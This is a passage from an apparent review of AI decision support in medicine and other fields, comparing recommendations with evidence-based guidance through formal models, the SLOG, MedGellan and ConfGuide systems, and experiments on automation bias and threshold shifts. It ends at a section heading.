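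The targeted bonus helped where people were better than the AI. But the overall gain of one percentage point is tiny compared with the differences between individuals. Groups of 60 would not normally be enough to distinguish it from chance, although Holstein and colleagues found it significant using a weighted test. The targeted group also worked more slowly, giving about 15.4 right answers per person (accuracy multiplied by images completed), against 16.3 with no bonus. Trading speed for accuracy in this way might suit a clinic with time to spare but not a crowded emergency department.

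Guidance gives people no answer to accept, so everyone has to make the effort to decide. The model doesn't cover what people do next, and a doctor in a hurry could skim the guidance and guess.

### Penalties for disagreeing

Recommendations may also change what people want. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider a judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge gets more blame than they would have without the advice. A doctor who skips a recommended test similarly risks a malpractice suit.

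If detaining a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one are equally bad, a judge should release anyone whose risk is 50% or less. In general, the cutoff is the loss from a needless detention divided by the sum of the losses from the two errors. Blame for ignoring a recommendation to detain adds to the judge's loss from a wrong release. If the added blame is twice as large as the original loss, the cutoff drops from 1/2 to 1/4. A judge who estimates the risk at 35% from their own evidence would then detain a defendant they would otherwise have released. In signal detection theory, the blame changes the judge's evidence threshold but not how well the judge can tell dangerous defendants from others.

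The judge's private knowledge then goes unused, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this loss can be large enough to make any recommendation worse than none. They propose having the software recommend detention less often, or give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. If there is no penalty when the software gives no recommendation, some rule of this kind always does at least as well as the judge alone and the software alone. Their argument extends to risk scores, since a judge may read a high score as advice to detain. Withholding middling scores can therefore improve decisions, even though it gives the judge less information.

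This is the strongest theoretical argument for guidance over recommendations, because a judge who received no recommendation can't be blamed for departing from one. It is weaker if a lawyer can later point to the arguments on the screen and ask why the judge ignored them.

The best decision for an AI to make isn't always the best one for it to recommend. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Participants knew each applicant's role, and the algorithm knew only a personality type. Either fact alone, used perfectly, would give the right decision 76% of the time. Participants got 69.5% of decisions right without advice and 76.2% right with the recommendations that would have been best if carried out automatically.

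Another algorithm ignored engineering applicants, because they were all good and the participants knew it. It focused its advice on the sales and communications applicants, whom participants were unsure about. This changed the recommendation for only one of the five personality types, and accuracy rose to 81.6%, better than either the participants or the best algorithm alone. However, the designers knew exactly how role, personality and ability were related, and a hospital or employer rarely has that knowledge.

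Sometimes the person and the institution want different things even without a recommendation. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, gives the example of a social worker who investigates too few reports of child abuse because investigations are a burden. Suppose the agency wants an investigation when the risk is above 30%, the worker investigates only above 60%, and the software estimates the risk in one case at 45%. If the worker's own knowledge will change that estimate to either 10% or 80%, the agency should let the worker decide, because the worker and the agency will agree either way. If that knowledge will change the estimate only to 35% or 55%, the agency should decide, because it would always want an investigation and the worker would never start one. Requiring a human decision in every case would therefore leave some children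 worse off.

A more precise score can also do harm if the worker always decides. Suppose a vague warning covers two groups of cases of equal size, one with an 85% risk and the other with a 45% risk. The average risk is 65%, so a worker with no other information investigates all of them. If the software separates the groups, the worker drops the 45% cases, which the agency wanted investigated.

### People who learn

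*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who improves, unlike the people in the models so far. The algorithm chooses which test results the doctor sees and never suggests an answer, so this is the closest of these models to guidance. The doctor weighs the results according to their own beliefs, which may be wrong.

In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the average squared error, while showing it adds the square of the difference between the true weight and the doctor's. The first test is the most informative, but leaving it out adds 0.09 and showing it adds 0.25, because the doctor overreacts to it. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore show only the other two tests, which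 gives a total error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for showing all three.

Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. With only two, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to use the best test. Teaching the doctor with all three tests therefore gives a lower total error once there are at least three patients.

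The right choice therefore depends on how quickly the doctor learns and how much the designer cares about later patients. Noti and colleagues call the second factor patience, and they prove that more patience or faster learning favours more informative tests. In an emergency it may be better to show what the doctor can already use. Teaching also gives the first patient a worse diagnosis so that later patients can get better ones, and the total doesn't show this.

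### What the models assume

This kind of learning needs feedback. Noti and colleagues assume that the doctor's beliefs approach the truth as the doctor uses a test more often, but doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. The people sorting galaxies without feedback did not improve over 150 images. For most of their results, Noti and colleagues also assume that the algorithm has access to the true weights, the doctor's initial beliefs and how fast the doctor learns.

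The other models have similar requirements. The deferral rule needs a reliable estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case. In Holstein and colleagues' model, the decision maker knows both their own chance of being right and the AI's, and in Xu's model, the agency knows exactly how the social worker's preferences differ from its own. If these estimates are wrong, a rule that is best in theory can send cases to the wrong party or withhold advice that would have helped.

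The models also require an agreed standard for a good decision, such as the true diagnosis or a fixed penalty for each kind of error. They can't supply that standard where patients' values differ.

Formal models prove that certain harms are possible, but they don't show how common those harms are. A doctor might double-count evidence, save effort and fear blame at once, and these effects could add up or cancel out. For example, a doctor who fears blame for missing a disease might check more carefully, which would offset the temptation to save effort.

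Most of the models reduce the AI's output to an answer, a probability or a signal with known accuracy. None of them describes how a doctor would respond to written guidance that is false or incomplete.

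## Systems that write guidance, tested with simulated doctors

Debodeep Banerjee, Stefano Teso, Burcu Sayin and Andrea Passerini have built three systems that write guidance for doctors. SLOG trains a model on the decisions its text leads to, MedGellan summarises a patient's records, and ConfGuide writes arguments for and against each finding that a classifier flags as possible. Very few doctors have tried these systems, and most of the evidence comes from simulated doctors, which are models that stand in for the doctor.

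### SLOG: training text on its effects

SLOG starts with a model that has learned to write chest X-ray reports by imitating radiologists. Imitation gives no extra weight to the details a diagnosis depends on, so Banerjee and colleagues train the model further on whether its text leads to correct decisions. Because no doctor could read every draft the model writes during training, the researchers use a second model, the surrogate, to predict how well a doctor would decide after reading a text.

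The procedure has four steps:

1. The report-writing model produces a text for each X-ray in a small part of the training data.
2. A doctor looks at the X-ray and the text and decides which of 14 labels apply. Most labels are diseases, but they include "no finding" and "support devices", such as tubes. Each answer gets a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The surrogate learns to predict those marks from the image and the text.
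4. The report-writing model produces texts for many more X-rays, the surrogate scores them, and training adjusts the model to raise the scores.

The last step minimises

loss = text error − *λ* × predicted decision quality.

The text error is high when the model gives low probability to the words radiologists wrote. Without this term, the model might learn odd phrases that the surrogate scores highly but that are unrelated to the X-ray. The number *λ* sets how much the surrogate's score counts, and when it is zero, SLOG is the same as ordinary training on reports.

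No person supplied the scores in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, although they describe SLOG as learning from human feedback. In the first version, from 2023, they scored each report by adding a point for every condition reported as present and subtracting one for every condition reported as absent, so a careful report on a healthy patient would score badly. Later versions use a simulated doctor, a classifier that takes the X-ray and the text and assigns the 14 labels. It learned from labels that an automatic tool had extracted from radiologists' written conclusions.

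### How much SLOG improved decisions

The tests measure decisions by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true findings that get a "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a set of X-rays contains 100 true findings, and a reader says "yes" 150 times, 50 of them correctly. Precision is 33% (50 of 150), recall is 50% (50 of 100) and F1, which combines the two, is 40%. A reader who said "yes" to everything would have perfect recall, but low precision would keep F1 low. Micro-F1 pools the answers for all conditions, so common conditions dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the separate F1 scores, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one.

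Banerjee and colleagues applied SLOG to three report-writing models. These are the micro-F1 scores in the version of March 2026:

| Report-writing model | Original model | Ordinary further training | SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 32.2% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| R2GenCMN | 29.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| R2GenMamba | 29.7% | 31.0% | 32.9% |

SLOG beat ordinary training by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Even in the best case, the simulated doctor identified only about a third of the true findings, and about two thirds of its "yes" answers were wrong.

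The surrogate may not have produced the gains. R2GenMamba gained most, but the surrogate's average score for its texts hardly moved, from 2.11 to 2.12. R2GenCMN gained least, although the average score for its texts rose from 1.85 to 2.02. Cutting the marked data from 10% of the training set to 1% also made little difference to R2GenCMN, which scored 31.9% instead of 32.0%. SLOG may need few marks, which would make it less work to use, or the marks may contribute little.

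The test also favours SLOG, because the surrogate learned what helps one simulated doctor and the same simulated doctor graded the results. A partial check used CheXbert, a program that identifies conditions in report text. SLOG's texts also had the highest micro-F1 on this check for all three models.

The choice of simulated doctor mattered more than the choice of guidance. In the March 2024 version, Banerjee and colleagues used an older type of classifier as the doctor, and the original R2Gen scored 25.4%. In the revised version, with a newer type of classifier, it scored 32.2%. Other details may also have changed, but the difference is about five times SLOG's gain over ordinary training.

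None of the X-ray tests included a reader who saw the image without any text. The tests can therefore show that SLOG writes better text than a similar model, but not that the text helps a doctor.

The revised version adds a test in which a pulmonologist labelled the same 55 cases with SLOG's text and with text from the ordinarily trained R2GenCMN, without knowing which model wrote each text. The pulmonologist found 46 of 100 true labels with SLOG's text and 36 with R2GenCMN's, but false alarms were also higher, at 143 compared with 108. Precision stayed at about 25%, and micro-F1 rose from 29.5% to 31.8%. Banerjee and colleagues argue that extra false alarms do less harm than missed disease, which is often true. But much of the change could come from the pulmonologist requiring less evidence to assign a label, since they assigned 189 labels with SLOG's text and 144 with R2GenCMN's.

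SLOG's text is also closer to a recommendation than the name "learning to guide" suggests. One sample says "again seen are bilateral pleural effusions with overlying atelectasis". Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) are two of the labels the doctor has to decide on, so the sentence gives both answers. The radiologist who reported on this X-ray was less certain, describing a shadow at the base of the right lung that could be fluid, collapse or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The words "again seen" also imply a comparison with an earlier X-ray, which the model never had.

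SLOG's training may encourage such sentences, because stating the right label is the simplest way to get a reader to choose it, and the loss does not penalise this.

### MedGellan: a summary in place of the record

Retraining a model with SLOG takes a lot of computing. *Medgellan* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses written instructions to an existing language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The model reads a patient's records in the order the hospital produced them. It produces a tentative diagnosis from the triage note, which records symptoms and vital signs on arrival at the emergency department, and revises it after reading the radiologist's report on the chest X-ray. It then writes a summary for the doctor, who sees neither the note nor the report.

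The instructions call this approach "Bayesian-inspired" because the triage note acts as a starting belief and the X-ray report as new evidence. But the model expresses its confidence only in words such as "high", "moderate" and "low", and doesn't calculate any probabilities.

The test covered 1,366 hospital admissions, with other language models playing the doctor. They had to predict the diagnoses at discharge, using the categories of ICD-10, the international system of disease codes. The table gives micro-F1 for each simulated doctor:

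| Simulated doctor | Triage note | Triage note and X-ray report | MedGellan's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 19% | 18% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 17% | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 8% | 11% | 13% |

Every reader scored best with the summary. But three of the four did worse with the triage note and X-ray report than with the note alone, which suggests that they handled raw records poorly. The summary could therefore have helped by making up for a weakness that doctors don't share. The smallest model gained most, which fits that explanation.

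Recall rose for all four readers, but precision fell for some. When Gemma read the summary instead of the raw records, its recall rose from 8% to 12% and its precision fell from 53% to 42%. Banerjee and colleagues consider this kind of trade-off worthwhile because it reduces missed diagnoses.

The larger Llama model both wrote the summary and made the diagnosis, so its result measures full automation rather than teamwork. It scored 22%, higher than any pairing of Llama's summary with a different simulated doctor. By the standard of complementarity, this simulation gives no reason to add a separate decision maker. All the scores are low, so the simulation isn't a good argument for automating diagnosis either.

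A more basic problem is that MedGellan's doctor gets less of the record than the machine does, even though one reason to have a person decide is that they may have information the machine lacks. If the summary omits a low oxygen reading, the doctor has no way to notice. A hospital could easily fix this by showing the original records alongside the summary.

Hiding the records also makes it harder to question the model's conclusions. Under its instructions, the model must not give a final diagnosis but must list the most probable concerns with confidence levels, such as "high likelihood of X". A doctor who reads "high likelihood of pneumonia" has in effect received a diagnosis and can check it only against the rest of the summary. Listing signs for and against pneumonia without a confidence level would be closer to guidance.

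### ConfGuide: choosing which findings to argue about

Unlike MedGellan, ConfGuide lets the doctor see the original image. A classifier first scores each of the 14 labels, and a filter keeps those that score above a cutoff. A medical language model, MedGemma, then writes two or three sentences for and against each remaining label. Its instructions are to name the most likely alternative explanation and to state plainly if it finds no support for the label.

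Banerjee and colleagues set the cutoff with conformal risk control, which limits an average error. Here the error is the share of a patient's true labels that the filter drops. If a patient has edema (fluid in the lungs) with a score of 0.7 and a pleural effusion with a score of 0.5, a cutoff of 0.6 drops the effusion, so the error is 1/2. A cutoff of 0.4 keeps both labels, so the error is zero.

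The method needs *n* X-rays with known answers, called the calibration set. Let *L*ᵢ(*c*) be the missed share on X-ray *i* with cutoff *c*, and let *α* be the highest average share that the designer will accept. The method picks the highest cutoff for which

(*L*₁(*c*) + … + *L*ₙ(*c*) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

Suppose the calibration set has nine X-rays and *α* is 0.45:

| Cutoff | Sum of the nine missed shares | (Sum + 1) / 10 |
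|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The method chooses 0.4, the highest cutoff that keeps the last column at or below 0.45. A simple average over the nine X-rays would have allowed 0.6, because 4.0/9 is about 0.44. The method adds 1 for the next patient, whose missed share is unknown but can't be more than 1. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) explains that the average over all *n* + 1 cases is then certain to stay within the limit. If the next patient is like those in the calibration set, their expected missed share also stays within the limit.

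This argument works only if lowering the cutoff can never increase the error. That is true of missed findings, because a lower cutoff only adds labels to the list, but not of false alarms, because each added label may be wrong. Angelopoulos has extended the guarantee to errors that can go up as well as down, but ConfGuide uses the original method.

The guarantee may also fail at a hospital whose patients or X-ray machines differ from those in the calibration set. It covers only the list that the filter passes on, so if the doctor then rejects a true finding, the final share of missed findings can exceed the limit.

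### What the filter decides alone

Banerjee and colleagues calibrated the filter on 202 X-rays and tested ConfGuide on 500 others. They set *α* at 0.45, so the filter could miss up to 45% of a patient's true labels on average. On the test X-rays it missed 43%. They could have chosen a stricter limit, but the classifier was too weak to make that attractive, as these figures from the calibration set show:

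| Average share of true labels missed | Labels kept per X-ray, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| 9% | 11.6 |
| 32% | 8.5 |
| 43% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 4.5 |

The test X-rays had 2.8 true labels each on average. To miss only 9%, the system would have to write arguments about nearly everything, which defeats the purpose of the filter. Banerjee and colleagues set the limit *α* at 0.45 because the error stayed flat over the widest range around that value, so a small change in *α* would make no difference. That stability is useful, but it isn't a basis for deciding how many missed findings a hospital's patients should accept.

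The 43% figure overstates how dangerous the filter was. Across the whole test set, it dropped 487 of 1,392 true labels, or 35%. Of those, 228 were support devices and 37 were "no finding". The other 222 were abnormalities, about 21% of the 1,069 in the set. More than half of these were an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the area around the heart and great vessels. The filter kept eight of nine collapsed lungs. But because the limit is on the average, another classifier could meet it by finding every support device, even if it missed collapsed lungs.

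The test involved 7,000 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of 14 labels on 500 X-rays. The filter settled nearly half of them (about 3,370) by dropping the label, so ConfGuide as tested is partly a deferral system. A real doctor looking at the X-ray could still notice a dropped finding and add it, if the software allowed that, but they might look less carefully for a condition the software hadn't mentioned.

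### Better on average, worse for edema

The main test used GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the doctor. Accepting every label that the filter kept gave a micro-F1 of 36.1%. When GPT-4o-mini was given the X-ray and could reject labels, the score rose to 47.1%, and adding the written arguments raised it to 50.8%. Having a reader check the labels accounted for 11 points of the 14.7-point gain that Banerjee and colleagues emphasise, and the arguments accounted for the other 3.7.

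With the arguments, GPT-4o-mini found about 54 more true labels and raised about 80 fewer false alarms, so that smaller gain wasn't just a shift in how readily it said "yes". When Qwen3-VL-8B, another small model, acted as the doctor, micro-F1 rose from 42.3% to 48.9%. It raised about 640 fewer false alarms but also found about 28 fewer true labels.

The average hides large differences between conditions. These are the numbers of true findings that GPT-4o-mini accepted:

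| Condition | True cases | Kept by the filter | Accepted without arguments | Accepted with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 153 | 127 | 91 | 122 |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 113 | 94 | 113 |
| Edema | 78 | 63 | 63 | 31 |
| Collapsed lung | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

For edema, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 81% to 40%, and its precision slipped from 49% to 48%. The number of "yes" answers fell from about 128 to 64. About half of the lost answers had been right, and the rest were false alarms. The arguments made GPT-4o-mini less likely to answer "yes" but no better at recognising edema. Qwen's recall for edema also fell, from 81% to 56%.

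The instructions may explain part of this. They require the case against every label to name an alternative and list expected features that are missing. In a published example, the case against edema is that the shadows are uneven and that Kerley B lines, a classic sign of fluid, are not clearly visible. Many patients with edema lack some classic signs, so a model can nearly always find such an objection, and a reader who gives every one full weight will miss real cases.

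But the simulated doctor, GPT-4o-mini, treated objections to an enlarged heart very differently. It could often have objected that a front-to-back view magnifies the heart, yet it accepted all 148 enlarged-heart labels that the filter had kept, including 35 false ones. Without ConfGuide's arguments, it had rejected 27 of them. Accepting every label happened to work better, because 19 of those 27 rejections were wrong, but the arguments are meant to stop doctors from accepting automated labels uncritically.

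A single score can obscure poor detection of collapsed lung, which can be an emergency. The filter flagged it on about 311 of the 500 X-rays and caught eight of the nine real cases. GPT-4o-mini found none of those eight with or without the arguments, while Qwen found two without them and none with them. Nine cases are too few to affect micro-F1 much. Macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, rose by less than one point for both readers.

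Two clinicians also tried ConfGuide, making 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues say it helped them identify some conditions and didn't help with a minority, but they give no scores. Thirty decisions are too few to support firm conclusions, and they acknowledge that a large study with doctors is still needed.

### Does guidance prevent automation bias "by construction"?

In the SLOG paper, Banerjee and colleagues claim that learning to guide prevents automation bias because people make all the decisions "by construction". In an earlier version, they also wrote that responsibilities "cannot be shifted".

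ConfGuide doesn't fully meet even the first part of the claim, since its filter makes nearly half the decisions in the test. SLOG and MedGellan leave every decision to the reader, but automation bias can still influence those decisions. For example, a confident paragraph about a wide heart shadow can sway a doctor.

Guidance can be slanted even when every statement in it is true. It might give two precise signs of an enlarged heart and only one vague remark against that diagnosis, or leave out the angle of the X-ray. Even fair guidance will often favor one side because the evidence does. If ConfGuide follows its instructions and writes that no feature supports a label, a busy doctor can treat that as a "no".

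In an ethical statement, Banerjee and colleagues accept that someone could misuse guidance to push doctors towards decisions that serve a hidden interest. Guidance that can steer doctors deliberately can also do so by accident. Banerjee and colleagues argue that understandable guidance and an expert reader should help to prevent misuse. This defence is reasonable for ConfGuide, since a radiologist can check a claim about the heart's border against the image, but much weaker for MedGellan, which hides the records.

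Evidence suggests that supporting material can persuade doctors whether or not the conclusion is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw a language model's answers. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the model was wrong, the share who resisted its advice fell from 92% without a supporting citation to 35% with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so those already inclined to agree may have judged the sources more generously. The model also gave recommendations rather than guidance. Even so, guidance consists largely of arguments for a diagnosis, which work much like supporting sources.

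Guidance removes the easiest form of automation bias, copying an answer without thinking. How much bias remains depends on how users behave, which can't be predicted from the software's design.

### What a simulated doctor can and cannot show

A simulated doctor can show whether a text contains information useful to a reader. SLOG's test on pictures of coloured shapes is a good example. A simple program read each description and applied six rules about the objects in the picture. Its micro-F1 was 97.1% with SLOG's descriptions and 95.1% with those of an ordinarily trained model. The program applied the same rules to both sets, without a human reader's opinions or habits, so the difference came from the text.

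Simulated doctors can also reveal faults in the guidance before patients are involved, such as instructions that make readers doubt edema. Few hospitals would ask doctors to read 500 X-rays twice to find such a fault. Researchers could also plant false arguments in the guidance and count how often the simulated reader follows them. None of the three systems' tests did this, although it would provide direct evidence on the claim about automation bias.

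The size of the benefit for a real doctor is much harder to simulate. It depends on what the doctor already sees in the image and how they combine it with the text, and a model may do both differently. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, doctors can get tired at the end of a shift or worry about a lawsuit, and they may have learned from years of practice to distrust a weak objection. The fall in edema recall could be specific to small models, or doctors could have problems that no model showed.

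*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models with people directly. In the original study, 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, worded with more or less confidence, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. For confidently worded answers about college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90% of the time. Under one set of instructions, one model relied on it 5% of the time, another 10%, and another 95%.

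Even the closest model, which was tested with a different method, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects such as mathematics and law were off by 8.3 points. Assuming no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the task was not medical, so newer models might do better as simulated doctors. But one of the larger models already ranked the conditions in nearly the same order as people did, although its rates were off by an average of 31 points. A simulated doctor might similarly help a team choose which version of its guidance to test on real doctors, even if it can't accurately predict how much that version would help.

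More capable models won't necessarily solve this problem. A simulated doctor has to make the mistakes that doctors make, including the ones caused by trusting a machine. A model that diagnosed every X-ray correctly, whatever guidance came with it, would be useless for testing that guidance.

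## Experiments comparing guidance with recommendations

Several experiments have given people, rather than simulated doctors, the same decisions to make with different forms of AI output. Many used tasks that need no training, such as guessing house prices, but three tested trauma doctors, airline pilots and intensive care physicians on problems from their own work.

### Separating skill from willingness to say yes

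Suppose two analysts each compare 100 pairs of fingerprints from the same person and 100 pairs from different people. The first declares a match for 80 of the same-person pairs and 20 of the different-person pairs. The second declares a match for 90 of the same-person pairs and 34 of the different-person pairs. The second analyst finds more true matches but also wrongly links more people to prints that aren't theirs. Signal detection theory can show whether the second analyst is better at reading fingerprints or just more willing to declare a match.

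The theory assumes that every case gives an impression of some strength, that true cases give stronger impressions on average, and that a person says yes when the impression passes a threshold. The hit rate *H* is the share of true cases that get a yes, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of false cases that get one. The function *Z* turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *Z*(0.5) is 0, *Z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *Z*(0.2) is −0.84. Two formulas then separate skill from threshold:

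*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well someone tells true cases from false ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence someone needs before saying yes. It is zero for someone who favors neither answer, positive for someone who needs more evidence, and negative for someone who needs less.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
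|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Readier analyst | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The analysts are almost equally skilled, and their overall accuracy is similar, at 80% and 78%. But the analyst who is more willing to declare a match makes 10 more true matches and 14 more false accusations. The extra errors might be worth accepting in cancer screening but not in a murder investigation.

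In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare five designs. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. The table shows how far each of the other groups' thresholds differed from that of the group with no AI.

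| Design | Difference in *c* from no AI | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Guidance (evidence to explore, no recommendation) | −0.09 | 0.137 |

All three designs that included a recommendation made people more willing to say yes. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this effect. Guidance took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

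However, Benk and Miller report tests of each design's threshold only against the group without AI. Recommendations differed significantly from that group and guidance did not, but this doesn't prove that the two differ from each other. Each figure in the table has a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were about the same size, a comparison between any two would have a similar error, so chance could explain the gap of 0.10 between guidance and a bare recommendation, but not the gap of 0.25 between guidance and a recommendation with an explanation. The clearest result is therefore about explanations, which designers often add to stop people from accepting answers too easily.

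A lower threshold wasn't obviously harmful in this task either, because people were initially very reluctant to say a theme was present. The baseline threshold, *c*, was 1.16 in the statistical model. Someone with the analysts' skill and that threshold would recognise only 37% of the themes that were present and wrongly accept 2% of those that weren't. Lowering the threshold by 0.19 would raise these figures to 45% and 4%. If half the puzzles contained the theme, accuracy would rise from 68% to 71%.

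Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but did not have a different threshold. However, the participants were members of the public, and the result concerns the average threshold. Showing that recommendations affect experts and novices equally would require comparing how much the threshold shifted in each group.

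### Biased advice and the way it is worded

A shift in threshold is more serious when it applies only to some people. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a prejudiced AI could cause such an uneven shift. In the experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people each read eight invented calls to a crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The man in a given call was white for some participants and African-American for others, and some versions mentioned that he was Muslim.

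One group had no AI. The others saw output from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. Training on just 2,000 short sentences made the biased version suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a message that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help.

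The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means that race or religion made no difference. If participants called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40% of African-American men.

| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
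| Others: African-American compared with white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differed significantly from 1, but for African-American men the uncertainty ranges for recommendations and flags overlap a lot. The data on how closely people followed the AI are more convincing. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied the clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82 (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a biased flag multiplied them by 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33).

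The unbiased model also had less influence when it gave flags instead of recommendations. Its recommendations multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, and its flags by 1.57. Among the other participants, flags had no significant effect whether the model was biased or not. Flags may have protected these participants from the model's bias simply because they ignored the flags. The calls had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether either form of advice led to better decisions.

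These flags contained no evidence and were close to recommendations, since the instructions told people to call the police when they expected violence. The flags differed from recommendations mainly in wording, which left the reader to decide what to do about the risk. This small change had a surprisingly large effect. But Adam and colleagues stated each man's race in the text, which may have put readers on their guard. They acknowledge that a name or a voice might have brought out prejudice that their participants didn't show.

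### Two tests of evidence for and against

Two experiments came closer to Miller's proposal by showing evidence for and against the options, but their results differed. Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Every group saw evidence, such as how much the house's age counted towards a price. The researchers measured the quality of people's judgements with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives something an 80% probability scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false.

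| | AI's answer and the evidence on it | The same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People made the best judgements when they saw evidence on all three prices, and they took no longer. Showing them only the evidence on the answer, with the answer itself hidden, worked badly because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was about and often fell back on their own impressions. Guidance needs to make clear which option each piece of evidence supports.

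Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which favours guidance. Compared with recommendations, guidance reduced agreement with wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, guidance lowers accuracy by 6.6*p* points and raises it by at most 20.6(1 − *p*), since a person who rejects one wrong price may still choose the other wrong one. These two amounts are equal when *p* is about 0.76. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, guidance would cause more wrong answers than it prevented above that level.

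The AI in the other experiment was right on 15 cases in 20, almost exactly at that point. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts, such as age, education and health, about each of four individuals. The participants estimated the chance that each individual earned more than the median income, and received a larger bonus for better estimates.

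| AI output | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| The AI's probability | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| The AI's probability and the evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 51.7 |

Brier scores did not differ significantly, which isn't surprising when each person made only four estimates. The AI alone scored 0.178. All the groups given evidence took significantly longer than those given no AI or only the AI's probability.

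The version with buttons is the closest to evaluative AI, because users decide what to look at and when. It had the worst average score. Only 63% of its users opened the evidence in every round, and most people who opened one side opened the other within seconds, which doesn't suggest that they were testing an idea of their own. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people without AI mentioned 3.1 facts on average, while the groups with AI averaged 1.6 to 2.0. Evidence from an AI may therefore replace some of a person's own thinking, as a recommendation can, although people who mentioned the AI may just have left out other facts they used.

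With only two options, evidence against a high income is also evidence for a low one. The method used to produce the evidence divides the AI's prediction among the facts, so someone could roughly reconstruct the withheld answer by adding up the bars on the chart. Le and colleagues' participants compared three prices, so they could at least see when two had similar support. But for one house, everyone followed misleading evidence that strongly favored a medium price, when the true price was high.

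### Professionals under time pressure

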